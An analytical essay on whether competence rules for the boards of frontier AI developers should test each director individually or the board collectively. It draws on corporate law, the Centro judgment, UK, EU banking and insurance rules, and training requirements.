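# Individual Expertise and Collective Board Suitability in Overseeing Frontier AI Developers

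## What a board oversees and how its competence can be judged

A board of directors holds final authority over a company's management. The directors choose who runs the company and decide how much risk it may take. Their competence can be judged individually or collectively. Individual suitability means that each director has the knowledge, skills and experience the role requires. Collective suitability means that the directors together have what the company's business and risks require.

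The choice between them matters for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering making the accord binding regulation. A board that could not understand what management told it might satisfy the wording of a promise of board oversight while overseeing very little.

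### What a board does

Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs OpenAI, Anthropic and many other large US companies, puts a company's business and affairs under the management or direction of its board. In a large company, the board usually directs, overseeing the executives who run the business from day to day. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015), the main international standard for corporate governance, which governments last revised in 2023, sets out the board's tasks. The board selects the chief executive, monitors their performance and replaces them when necessary. It reviews strategy, budgets and business plans, and oversees large investments and acquisitions. It also decides what kinds of risk the company will accept in pursuit of its goals, and how much of each.

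The power to dismiss the chief executive is the most drastic of these, and OpenAI's board used it in November 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the directors removed Sam Altman on the grounds that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and four days later he was back, while most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. More technical knowledge probably would not have saved that board. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety, and the directors lacked support afterwards. Competence is one condition of good oversight, but a competent board can still be defeated if it lacks support.

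An executive director sits on the board and also helps manage the company; the chief executive is often one. A non-executive director has no management duties and oversees those who do. Some countries put both kinds on a single board, while others separate them into a management board and a supervisory board above it. EU law calls either arrangement a "management body". An AI company's executives will nearly always know more about its technology than the people who oversee them, so if a competence test assesses all directors together, the executives' knowledge can hide a gap among the non-executives.

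Under Delaware's default rules, a majority of the directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so three members of a seven-person board can carry a motion if only four attend. A company's bylaws may raise either threshold, or lower the quorum to as little as a third, in which case two votes out of seven could be enough. Unless the company's charter provides otherwise, each director's vote counts the same, however well that director understands the matter.

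Boards delegate much of their detailed work to committees, small groups of directors with a defined subject such as audit, pay or risk. A Delaware committee may consist of a single director, and the board can give it nearly all of its powers, with exceptions such as changing the bylaws. *Recent Developments for Directors*, by Thompson, Halverstam and Cooper of the law firm Latham & Watkins, reports that nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have assigned AI oversight to a particular committee. Among AI developers, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found board-level risk committee oversight at only three of 12 providers, and in most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead with a model. OpenAI has one of the stronger arrangements on paper. Stokel-Walker notes that its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even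 if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

Committees let a few directors study a subject in depth, but under the OECD standard the board as a whole remains fully responsible for decisions unless the law provides otherwise. A director with no background in security may therefore have to answer for a security decision that two colleagues examined on the board's behalf.

All of this work depends on information, most of which comes from management. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) describes how boards meet periodically and their part-time members rely heavily on what executives present to them. The OECD recommends giving non-executives direct access to people such as the internal auditor and the head of risk, and letting them take independent advice at the company's expense. Even with that access, directors have to know what to ask for. Suppose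 management reports that tests found no dangerous capability in a new model. A director who knows how such tests work will ask how hard the testers tried to draw the capability out, and whether they tested the version the company means to release. A director without that knowledge will accept the result without asking these questions.

### Knowledge, skills and experience

Rules on directors usually group knowledge, skills and experience together, but a person can have any one of them without the others. Knowledge is what a director understands, such as how a company trains a model or what a statute requires. Skills are what a director can do, such as reading a set of accounts or pressing a chief executive who has not answered a question. Experience is what a director has practised in earlier positions, where their actions had real consequences.

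When Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, was joining its board, it cited his experience overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. Experience bringing risky products to the public under regulatory scrutiny may be very useful to an AI company, but it is different from knowing how a language model works. Directors assessed only on AI knowledge would get no credit for such experience, although under a broad criterion such as "relevant experience," it might be counted as AI expertise.

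Qualifications on paper are a weak guide to any of the three. In draft guidelines on who may direct a bank or investment firm, ESMA and EBA (2026), the EU authorities for securities markets and banking, tell assessors to look beyond degrees and years of service to what the person did, and in what size and type of business. Under the guidelines, executives need substantial practical experience in management, while non-executives need to be able to challenge the executives constructively, which they may have learned to do in an academic or administrative post.

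The same draft covers honesty, reputation, independence of mind and time for the job. Directors cannot pool most of these qualities. One director's integrity does not make up for a colleague's lack of it, so the two authorities require it of every member, whatever the size of the firm. But a board can plausibly rely on one member's expertise, so a test of expertise could reasonably apply either to each director or to the board as a whole.

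### Three things a rule can test

A competence rule can apply to each director, the board as a whole, or the holder of one particular seat. The draft by ESMA and EBA includes all three kinds of rule, so it is a convenient source of examples.

The test of each director sets a minimum level of competence. Under the draft, every member needs an up-to-date understanding of the business and its risks, at a level that fits their responsibilities. This includes areas that another member handles, because all members are jointly accountable for them, so a finance specialist who knew only finance would not pass.

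For the board as a whole, the draft requires that the members between them cover every area of knowledge the business needs. It adds that enough members should know each area "to allow a discussion of decisions to be made". One specialist per subject would probably fall short, because that person could inform the board but no other member would know enough to debate them as an equal. The two authorities also apply most of the collective criteria separately to executives and non-executives, so under those criteria the chief executive's knowledge doesn't count towards the competence of the non-executives meant to check it.

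A test for one seat judges a director against the requirements of that position. In a bank, the board member responsible for preventing money laundering must have good knowledge of how it happens and how to control it, but the other members don't need the same level of knowledge. A comparable rule for an AI developer might require the chair of its safety committee to have worked on AI safety. The rule would guarantee one specialist director, meaning someone with deep and recent working experience in a field the board must oversee, but it would not change the rest of the board.

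These tests also apply at different times. A new appointment calls for an assessment of both the new director and the whole board. When a director leaves, the remaining members are individually as suitable as before, but the board may have lost its only security expert and become collectively unsuitable. A change of strategy can also make a board collectively unsuitable, even if no one leaves. This seems to be a real risk for AI developers because their products change so fast.

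### Who applies the test, and what follows from failing it

The company is usually the first to judge its board's competence. The board, often through a nomination committee, works out what it lacks and looks for candidates to fill the gap. The OECD standard refers to defining the "collective or individual profile" that the company needs. A company can also write requirements into its own constitution. Delaware law requires only that a director be a natural person, and leaves any other qualification to the certificate of incorporation or the bylaws. Once in office, directors owe the company and its shareholders duties of loyalty and care, according to Delaware's public guide to its corporate law. In the OECD's account, care includes acting on a fully informed basis, which obliges directors to inform themselves but does not require them to have expertise when they join.

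In practice, whoever appoints a company's directors decides what counts as competent. Shareholders can elect directors by whatever standard they like. In Delaware, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally also remove a director with or without cause, though if the directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need cause by default. At the leading AI developers, ordinary shareholders don't hold much of this power. According to Stokel-Walker, a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's commercial company.

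In some industries, a public supervisor checks the company's judgement of its own board. Banking is the standard case. The powers that ESMA and EBA describe range from imposing conditions and ordering improvements in a member's knowledge, to moving responsibilities between members or replacing a member, to withdrawing the firm's licence. A company that assesses itself has only milder remedies, such as training a director, recruiting another, or declining to nominate someone again.

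The remedy also depends on whether one director or the whole board falls short. A director who fails an individual standard is easy to identify. When a board fails a collective standard, there may be no one at fault, since each member may be excellent but too many have the same expertise. The company can then recruit someone new, train a current director, or ask one to step down, and a supervisor enforcing the standard has to decide how far to make that choice for it.

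### Four fields of knowledge

Any test needs a list of what directors should know. For a frontier AI developer, four fields cover most of the ground:

- **AI technology and safety** allows directors to judge whether the evidence about what a model can do, and about how well its safeguards work, supports management's conclusions.
- **Security** allows them to judge whether the company can protect its models and systems against theft, sabotage and misuse.
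- **Public policy and law** allows them to see which obligations bind the company, how governments may respond to its decisions, and who outside it stands to be harmed.
- **Commerce and finance** allows them to judge whether the company can pay for its plans, and to notice when the need for revenue is driving a decision that management presents as technical.

The four areas overlap. Whether a model could help someone attack a computer network is a question about both AI and security, and the answer may have legal consequences. The list could also be much longer, as in the ESMA and EBA draft, which names fourteen areas for a bank, but four are enough to show where the disagreement lies.

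### Two boards with the same expertise

Two hypothetical boards each have eight non-executive directors. Each director has a rating from 0 to 4 in each of the four fields, where 0 means no knowledge, 1 means enough to follow a discussion and ask sensible questions, and 4 means deep, recent working experience. On the first board, every director has a 1 in all four fields. On the second, every director has a 4 in one field and a 0 in the other three, with two specialists for each field.

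| | Even board | Concentrated board |
|---|---|---|
| Total rating, all fields | 32 | 32 |
| Total rating in each field | 8 | 8 |
| Directors who can follow a discussion in a given field | 8 | 2 |
| Highest rating in a given field | 1 | 4 |

The totals are identical, so any difference in how well these boards oversee a company comes from how the expertise is spread. Adding up ratings is a simplification, since eight people who have each read an introduction to cryptography don't have the expertise of two cryptographers. If every director had to score at least 1 in every field, the even board would pass and the concentrated one would fail. The results would be reversed if the board instead needed at least one specialist in each field.

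Suppose management wants to release a model, and its paper on security contains a mistake that only a specialist would catch. The even board discusses the paper intelligently but misses the mistake. On the concentrated board, two of the eight directors catch it. If the release needs the board's approval, which takes five votes, they must persuade two colleagues to withhold theirs. If management can release the model unless the board votes to stop it, they must persuade three, because stopping it also takes five votes. None of those colleagues can check the argument, so they have to defer, accepting the judgement of either the specialists or management without testing it.

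Which board oversees better therefore depends on what share of dangerous mistakes a moderately informed director could catch, and on how reliably specialists persuade colleagues who cannot follow their reasoning. A rule about board expertise has to meet further conditions. It must work for companies that would rather not comply, it must rest on something an outsider can verify, and there must be enough qualified people willing to serve. Requiring both the minimum and the specialists would take more expertise in total, as well as a different spread of it. On the scale used here, a board of eight on which every director scores at least 1 in every field and each field has one specialist needs a total of 44, while each of the boards compared here has 32.

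## The case for a competence bar that every director must meet

The even board described above would meet a competence bar, a minimum required of every director, but the concentrated board would not. Supporters of a bar think the concentrated board has the more dangerous weakness. Their argument starts with how boards vote and whom the law holds responsible afterwards.

### Votes and responsibility

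If the concentrated board's two security specialists warn that thieves could steal a model and the chief executive says it is safe, the other six directors settle the matter by deciding whom to trust. The chief executive has large advantages, having overseen the papers, chosen who presents them and probably spent more time with each director than the specialists have.

A specialist director might have outdated knowledge or be too close to former colleagues in management, and directors with no expertise in the field would have no way to notice. A director with even a modest understanding of security can ask the specialist to explain a step in their reasoning that doesn't seem to follow.

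Since all eight directors answer for the decision, it also seems reasonable to require each of them to be able to understand what they are approving. Without that requirement, each director can easily leave the shared duty to the other seven.

Suppose a board paper contains a mistake that a moderately informed reader has a one-in-five chance of noticing. The chance that at least one reader notices is 36% with two such readers and 83% with eight, as long as the eight read the paper separately and don't all have the same blind spots. But if each of the eight counts on the others and reads the paper properly only one time in four, the chance falls to 34%, slightly below the figure for two directors who always read it. These numbers are invented, but a board clearly gains little from having many competent directors if they don't do the reading. Much of the law that supports a competence bar is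 meant to make directors do that reading.

### What the Centro directors should have noticed

The best-known example is the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), known as the Centro case after the property business involved. In September 2007, Centro's directors approved the annual accounts of two linked groups of companies. One set of accounts classed about $1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. It also left out guarantees of about US$1.75 billion that the group had recently given for an associated company's short-term debts. The other set misclassified about $500 million more. The regulator sued the directors, and Justice Middleton found that all seven, including six non-executives, had breached their duty of care and diligence. He left any penalties for a later decision.

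Nobody accused the directors of dishonesty, and the judge called them "intelligent, experienced and conscientious people". The non-executives had done roughly what non-executives normally did at the time. Management had assured them that the accounts complied with accounting standards, and the auditors, PwC, had cleared the accounts. Three of the non-executives sat on a committee that oversaw the accounts in more detail. An experienced auditor, testifying for the non-executives, said it would be "rare indeed" for someone in their position to notice a failure to comply with accounting policies. Management, the auditors, the committee and the full board had all missed the error, and people at each stage could assume that someone else had checked.

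The judge decided that directors can't leave some documents to other people. Under Australian law, each director has to approve the financial statements, so each had to read and understand them and compare them with what they already knew about the company. As a more general minimum, he said a director should have "at least a rudimentary understanding of the business", know its fundamentals, keep informed about its activities and finances, and bring "a questioning mind" to all of it.

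For the accounts, directors needed to understand basic accounting concepts. *The Centro decision*, a summary of the case by the law firm JWS, gives the most important example, which is that directors have to know what "current" and "non-current" liabilities are. A current liability is, broadly, one that the company must pay within 12 months.

This is a fairly low bar. Directors didn't have to know every accounting standard, check the figures or repeat the auditors' work. Middleton left open whether they should know accounting standards in general, because these accounts required knowing only the basic elements of one or two. He also discussed a New Zealand prosecution of the directors of Feltex, a carpet maker, where the court accepted that directors could rely on specialists to apply complex new accounting rules. Middleton agreed that directors may rely on specialist advice, but the Centro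 directors already had information, much of it in their own board papers, that contradicted the accounts.

The judgment's passage on expertise is the most useful for choosing between individual and collective tests. The judge wanted boards to have varied expertise, but held that a director's duty goes beyond "simply representing a particular field of experience or expertise". Directors must pay attention to matters that ought to prompt questions, even outside their own field. A humble background does not lower the standard either. The judgment cites an earlier Australian case in which the court refused to expect less of a director who had left school at 14 and worked for most of his life as a market gardener.

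The ruling doesn't transfer directly to AI developers. Australian judgments don't bind Delaware courts, although Middleton drew partly on an American case, *Francis v United Jersey Bank* (1981), for the remark that a director is not an ornament. A larger difference is that the law required each Centro director to approve the document in question. The same reasoning would fit an AI company's safety report most naturally if a law or the company's own rules required every director to approve it. A Centro standard for AI safety would probably have to start with the creation of a document that carries this requirement.

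The two kinds of error at Centro suggest what a non-specialist could be expected to catch. Spotting debt in the wrong category took a little accounting knowledge, while spotting the missing guarantees mostly took memory, since the directors knew about them or should have. Similarly, if the directors of an AI developer learn in June that an intruder got into the company's systems, and the safety report they receive in September doesn't mention it, they don't need a background in security to ask why. Other gaps would take some knowledge to see. For instance, a director would need to know what the company has promised to do when a model crosses one of its safety thresholds to notice that it hadn't done it.

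The Centro directors also argued that they had too much to read. One set of board papers ran to more than 1,180 pages. The judge answered that a board controls the information it receives, and that directors may need more time if there is a lot of it.

Many directors now have AI systems summarise long papers for them. According to *AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026), the same court considered this habit in *ASIC v Bekier*, a 2026 case about the casino company Star Entertainment. The court objected to a "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on summaries without any agreed policy, though not to the use of AI as such. It added that technology can help directors understand papers but can't replace their judgement. Neely concedes that the ruling doesn't make a board liable for using a summary tool. A further difficulty at an AI developer is that a director could easily end up using the company's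 own model to summarise a report on whether that model is safe.

### A minimum that rises with expertise

UK law sets its minimum by statute. Under section 174 of the Companies Act 2006, *Duty to exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence* (2019 version), a director must show the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person who has both of the following:

- the general knowledge, skill and experience that one may reasonably expect of someone carrying out that director's functions in relation to the company
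- the general knowledge, skill and experience that the director actually has

The first of these is an objective minimum, which a director can't escape by pleading ignorance, and the second can only raise the standard. According to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, the courts traditionally expected no more skill of directors than someone with their particular knowledge and experience could be expected to show. Less knowledgeable directors were therefore held to a lower standard. Courts later added an objective element, borrowed from insolvency law, and Parliament wrote it into the Act.

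If a UK AI company has a former diplomat and a former machine-learning researcher on its board, both must understand the business as well as anyone in their position reasonably should. If a report on a new model contains an error that only a researcher would recognise, the diplomat has probably done nothing wrong by missing it, but the researcher may have. If the diplomat later chairs the safety committee, the minimum standard the diplomat must meet rises, because the statute bases that standard on the functions a director carries out.

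Section 174 therefore supports the idea of a minimum for every director, but unlike a competence bar that a company or regulator might apply before an appointment, it doesn't keep unqualified people off boards. Courts use it to judge what directors did, usually after something has gone wrong. Supporters of a bar can fairly say that this is too late for an AI developer, whose worst mistakes might be impossible to reverse. Directors also owe the duty to the company, not to outsiders whom a dangerous model might hurt. The statute may also discourage experts from joining boards, since it holds them to a higher standard than colleagues in the same role who know less.

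### EU rules that make directors learn

Two EU laws require directors themselves to learn. One, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), addresses ICT risk, the risk that computer systems fail or are attacked, in 20 kinds of financial business, including banks, insurers and crypto-asset firms. Under Article 5(4), members of the management body must "actively keep up to date with sufficient knowledge and skills" to understand and assess that risk and its effect on the business. They must also take specific training regularly, in proportion to the risk. Other parts of DORA can apply to a technology company that supplies banks, but this duty applies only to the financial businesses.

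The European Union's NIS2 Directive (2022) covers cybersecurity at "essential" and "important" entities, which include providers of cloud computing, data centres and search engines. A company that trained AI models would probably be covered because it provided services like these, not because it trained models. Under Article 20(2), each member state must require, through national law, that members of management bodies take training so that they can identify risks and assess how the organisation manages them. The article sets no frequency for the training. Directors need it because, under Article 20(1), management bodies must approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures and oversee how it carries them out, and can be held liable if it breaches its security obligations.

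Both duties fall on the members themselves, so a board can't satisfy them by relying on one well-informed member. But the two laws differ in how they are enforced against individuals who fall short. Under DORA, supervisors can inspect a business, demand documents, order it to correct a breach and impose penalties set by national law. They can also apply these measures to individual board members, subject to national law. Once a penalty decision is final, they normally publish it and name those responsible, unless that would be disproportionate. Member states may use criminal penalties instead of administrative ones.

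NIS2's penalties look more severe but are less closely tied to training. The fines it sets apply to breaches of the articles on security measures and incident reporting, with a maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities. National law determines any fine for failing to train directors. Authorities can order an essential entity to correct that failure and, if it misses the deadline, seek to temporarily ban its chief executive or legal representative from managing it. The ban does not cover ordinary non-executives who did not complete the training, or anyone at an important entity.

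Neither article sets a syllabus, a number of hours or an exam, but the European Central Bank expects directors of the banks it supervises to train on these risks at least once a year, according to Skadden's *ECB Mandates Board Expertise in Addressing ICT and Security Risks* (2024). It is much easier for an inspector to check that a director attended than to establish that the director now has "sufficient knowledge and skills", so there is a danger that certificates of attendance will be accepted as proof of competence.

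The best objection to a low bar is that a day's course can teach directors what a capability test is without teaching them to doubt a result, or to keep asking questions when the chief executive is impatient to move on. Whether this objection holds depends on what the training covers and whether anyone checks its effects.

### Getting a non-specialist up to the bar

Induction training teaches a new director about the company, its business and its risks. Continuing training keeps that knowledge current. The Centro judgment describes a similar division, in which directors acquire an understanding of the business and then remain obliged to keep informed.

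A former diplomat or a pharmaceutical executive joining an AI developer's board would do better to start by following one recent model from the decision to train it through to its release than by attending general lectures on machine learning. They could read what the board received at each stage, ask the model's testers what they could not test, and ask the security team which attacks worried them most. They would also need to learn what the company's safety rules commit it to do and who may grant exceptions. By the end, they should be able to read the next safety report without help and come to the meeting with questions.

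Some of the directors' training should come from outside the company, preferably from people who disagree with it. Management knows the company best, but a board that learns everything from management will also learn management's assumptions. In the arithmetic above, eight directors did much better than two because they could notice different things. If all eight take the same course from the same team, they may all miss the same mistake, and the board loses much of the benefit the bar was meant to provide.

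Training works if directors know more afterwards and then behave differently. A test before and after the course would measure the change in knowledge, but conduct is harder to measure. A researcher could compare how often trained and untrained directors send papers back, ask for more evidence or vote against management. However, the comparison would be misleading because a board that already takes its work seriously is also more likely to arrange good training.

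Centro shows that knowledgeable directors can still miss an obvious problem. The judge found that the accounting concepts were not complicated and that directors who focused on the accounts could have seen the omissions "without difficulty". The directors were experienced businessmen who failed to apply what they knew, so another accounting course would probably have added little. One case can't show that training is useless, but regulators should be cautious about treating attendance at training under DORA or NIS2 as proof of better oversight until someone has measured what trained directors do.

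A practical exercise would be a better test than an attendance record. The company or an outside examiner could give each director a practice safety report that omits something serious, such as an earlier incident or an untested safeguard. The director would have a few days to read it before questioning the people presenting it. Someone who had memorised the vocabulary but accepted whatever they heard would do badly. The exercise wouldn't reproduce the pressure of a real release decision, but it would test judgement much more directly than a quiz, and a supervisor could inspect the results.

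### How quickly the knowledge goes out of date

Directors of an AI developer also have to learn about a technology that is changing quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by the evaluation group METR in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

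If that rate holds, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over *t* months. The table compares this with growth at half that rate.

| Time since the director's last training | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10.1 times | 3.2 times |

METR found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on its newer tasks. On this trend, a director who learned that figure on the first day of a six-month induction would find it had risen to about 86 hours by the last. By a yearly refresher, it would be roughly 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

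Some people doubt that benchmarks of this kind describe real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

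Even in the table's slower column, which allows for some of this disagreement, a director who trains once a year can be wrong by a factor of three. The dispute is also a reason for directors to understand how people measure AI capabilities, because a director who has memorised one figure can't tell whether it describes the work that matters to a decision. METR warns in its report that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

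Some of a director's knowledge ages more slowly. What the newest model can do may change within months, but the reasons a test might understate a model's abilities change much more slowly, and the habit of asking what a report leaves out hardly changes at all. Induction should spend most of its time on the more durable knowledge and leave current figures to regular briefings.

Even basic concepts can change, though, as the Centro case shows. Australia had recently adopted new accounting standards with materially different criteria for classifying debt, and neither management nor the auditors pointed this out to the directors. A director who remembered the old rule could have applied it confidently and reached the wrong answer. But one of the notes to the accounts stated in plain English that debt counted as current unless the group had an unconditional right to put off repayment for at least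 12 months. Directors with out-of-date training would have learned the new rule by reading the accounts carefully.

An AI developer would do better to brief its directors whenever something important changes than to rely on a yearly course. Good reasons for a briefing include a new model, a revised safety policy, a serious incident or the discovery that a standard test no longer works. DORA's wording allows this approach, since it requires directors to actively keep up to date and ties their training to the risk. If a rule required only yearly attendance, a director could comply while being badly out of date for most of the year.

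### How high to set the bar

A demanding bar would sharply shrink the pool of possible directors, because an AI developer's board needs knowledge of four fields. If one in four otherwise suitable candidates could clear the bar in each field, and knowing one field made a candidate no more likely to know another, only one in 256 would clear all four. Many people who could pass a hard test of AI knowledge have probably worked for the leading developers or invested in them, so the bar might make the board less independent.

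The Centro directors raised a version of this objection, arguing that a strict duty to understand the accounts would make the boardrooms of Australia "empty overnight". The judge didn't believe it, pointing out that directors generally have good pay and prestige and that the role would keep attracting capable people. That answer was reasonable for basic accounting, which most experienced directors already know or can learn in a few days, but it would be much less convincing if a rule required every director to understand machine learning as a researcher does.

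The company can instead set the bar at a level a capable person could reach during induction. If nine in ten candidates could reach it in each field, about two-thirds would reach it in all four, and the company could choose among them for other qualities. It could also appoint someone who falls short in one field and give them a deadline to catch up. It would then need to say what happens if they miss the deadline, because the bar would not be a requirement if they could stay on indefinitely.

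A bar at this level shouldn't make directors much more alike, since it requires only a little common knowledge. A cryptographer who learns to read a balance sheet, for example, still brings expertise in cryptography. But a bar this low also has limited benefits, since a board that only just cleared it would still miss specialist errors, as the even board did.

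## The case for judging the board as a whole

A board on which everyone can follow the discussion may still have nobody who can find a flaw in a cryptographic design or a loan agreement. Supporters of collective suitability worry more about this than about directors who can't follow each other's subjects. They would rather appoint people who each know one field deeply, even if the cryptographer knows little about debt.

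People at the top of a demanding field have usually spent most of their working lives in it, so a test of general knowledge is hardest for the candidates a board would find most difficult to replace. An easier test is less of an obstacle, but tests tend to add subjects over time. If nine in ten candidates pass in each field, as in the earlier example, the share who pass in every field falls from about two-thirds with four fields to 23% with fourteen, the number in the draft EU guidelines for banks.

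Boards also exist to pool judgement. A company has several directors rather than one partly because each can see things the others can't. The law gives decisions to the board as a whole, so it seems natural to ask what its members know between them.

How much this matters depends on the mistakes a company is likely to make. In an invented example, a specialist has a 60% chance of noticing a particular error and a moderately informed director has a 2% chance. If they all read separately, two specialists would catch it 84% of the time and eight moderately informed directors 15% of the time. The eight would match the two specialists only if each had about a one-in-five chance. On these figures, a collective test favours the better board when the dangerous errors are obscure, provided that the specialists can persuade their colleagues to act.

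### How EU insurance law tests a board

The fullest example of a collective test comes from Solvency II, the main EU law on insurers. It consists of a directive, a more detailed regulation made under it, and guidelines from EIOPA, the EU authority for insurance and pensions. EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015), which contains the governance guidelines, named poor-quality managers as the most common problem at insurers that had failed. That finding supports testing the people in charge, but it doesn't show whether the failures came from weak individuals or from badly assembled boards.

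The guidelines list five fields that the members of an insurer's board must cover between them:

- insurance and financial markets, including what policyholders know and need
- the insurer's business strategy and business model
- its system of governance, which includes understanding its risks and judging whether its controls work
- financial and actuarial analysis, meaning the ability to interpret the insurer's figures, spot the main problems and act on them
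- the regulatory framework, and the capacity to adapt when it changes

EIOPA describes most of these fields by what the board should be able to do, which is a better starting point than a list of degrees. It also expects more in some fields than in others. A board needs a "detailed understanding" of its own company's strategy, but only awareness and understanding of the wider market.

EIOPA does not expect each board member to be an expert in every area, but the regulation requires each to have the qualifications, skills and experience for the tasks the insurer assigns to them. Article 273 of the regulation, which EIOPA's *Fit and proper requirements* sets out in full, requires insurers to take those duties into account when they assess members, so that the board has an appropriate diversity of qualifications. A lawyer who oversees compliance can therefore pass without being able to calculate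 the insurer's reserves, as long as another member understands them.

The insurer assigns each director's duties, so it helps set the test that director must pass. It could make a weak director "fit" by giving them very little to do. The collective test limits the damage, because the insurer must still find the missing knowledge elsewhere on the board.

Even under Solvency II, a board can't easily leave some subjects to one member. Under the guidelines, the board and the others who run an insurer should demonstrate an overall understanding of how it values its assets and liabilities, and of the uncertainties involved. If an actuary were the only member who understood the valuations, the board as a whole could hardly be said to understand them. Insurers also fall under DORA, so each director needs some understanding of cyberattacks, even though the board can pool its actuarial knowledge.

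### When a member leaves

An insurer may fail the collective test as soon as the only actuary on its board resigns. EIOPA expects the insurer to be able to show "at all times" that the board's collective knowledge is adequate, including when the insurer replaces a member. The guidelines include no grace period. A careful insurer would have a successor start before the actuary left, or would have already trained a second director in the subject.

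The insurer must notify its supervisor when it appoints someone to help run the company, and provide the information needed to assess them. EIOPA's guidelines do not require the supervisor to approve the appointment beforehand, though member states may require advance notice. Where they don't, the supervisor might learn that the replacement is not an actuary only after they have joined the board.

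A recent amendment adds the collective test to the directive itself. According to a summary in the European Parliament's *Amendments to the Solvency II Directive* (2025), board members must at all times collectively have sufficient knowledge, skills and experience to perform their duties. Honesty is still judged individually, and a serious conviction for money laundering within at least the previous ten years disqualifies a person. Member states have until 29 January 2027 to adopt the changes, which apply from the following day under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

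The list of fields has a weaker legal footing than the duty to cover them, because it comes from EIOPA's guidelines, which do not bind anyone by themselves. Each national supervisor has two months to declare whether it will comply, and EIOPA makes any refusal public. But a supervisor that agrees must make insurers follow the guidelines, so an insurer in that country would notice little difference from a binding rule.

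The guidelines may also get shorter. In April 2026 EIOPA opened its *Consultation on the shortening of additional Guidelines under Solvency II*, which covers 13 sets of guidelines, including those on governance. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*, reports that EIOPA proposes to cut around 83 of 294 guidelines, with the revised versions taking effect on 30 January 2027.

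One justification for the cuts is that supervisors already follow some of the guidelines routinely. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) replies that this routine may exist because of the guidelines and could fade as staff change. The point also applies well to the five fields, though the association did not have them in mind. Without a list of fields, a board required to have "sufficient knowledge" can decide that whatever its members already know is sufficient.

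### Softer versions in the UK and Australia

Codes for listed companies also treat skills as belonging to the board as a whole, but they leave far more to the company. The main British code, the Financial Reporting Council's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), works on a "comply or explain" basis, so companies may depart from its detailed Provisions if they publicly explain why. Companies in the main UK listing category must, however, apply its broader Principles, one of which is that a board and its committees should have a combination of skills, experience and knowledge.

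A company therefore can't avoid the Principle simply by offering an explanation, but the Principle is easy to meet. It doesn't specify any fields or level of skill, so even a board of two accountants and a lawyer would have the required combination of skills.

In Australia, the ASX Corporate Governance Council's *Corporate Governance Principles and Recommendations* (fourth edition, 2019) asks listed companies to disclose a skills matrix, a table of the skills on the board. Companies that don't must explain why. Investors can then question the matrix at the annual meeting. However, the matrix may show either the skills the board has or those it is looking to acquire, so a company could follow the recommendation by listing only skills it hopes to add.

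| Instrument | What it asks of the board together | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Solvency II Directive, as amended | Sufficient knowledge, skills and experience at all times | Binding through national law, from 30 January 2027 |
| Solvency II delegated regulation | The qualifications and experience needed in the relevant areas of the business | Binding on insurers directly |
| EIOPA guidelines | Cover of five named fields | Supervisors comply or explain; insurers must follow where their supervisor complies |
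| UK Code | A combination of skills, experience and knowledge | Listed companies must apply the Principle; the Provisions are comply or explain |
| ASX recommendations | A published skills matrix | Listed companies follow it or explain why not |

Only the EIOPA guidelines specify which fields a board must cover. The lack of such a list in the others would matter a great deal for a frontier AI developer, because a board of investors and software executives could truthfully report a broad mix of skills even if no member understood security.

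### The banks' case against testing every director

The dispute over individual and collective tests resurfaced in 2026, when ESMA and EBA consulted on their draft guidelines for directors of banks and investment firms. Under the draft's explanatory text, members of the management body should know about climate risks, such as flood damage to the property securing a bank's loans. The European Banking Federation, the trade association for Europe's banks, replied on 22 May in *EBF Comments to the ESMA/EBA Draft Joint GLs* (2026). It argued that the requirement should apply "to the management body as a whole" and not to each member.

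The federation made the same argument about other subjects. It asked for the draft to drop its requirement that every member understand all the areas the board must cover collectively, warning that directors would need a granular understanding of frameworks as technical as the EU's AI Act and DORA. It also opposed naming money-laundering controls and data protection as separate areas of individual knowledge, arguing that specialist staff already handle them and that a board "is not a technical-operational body".

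The federation's practical concern is that fewer people will qualify as independent directors if they must know more subjects, and that women will be particularly scarce in the smaller pool. It offered no figures for either effect. The concern is plausible if the test is demanding, especially as regulators also want more varied boards. EIOPA (2025), for instance, has issued guidelines on diversity in choosing insurers' board members.

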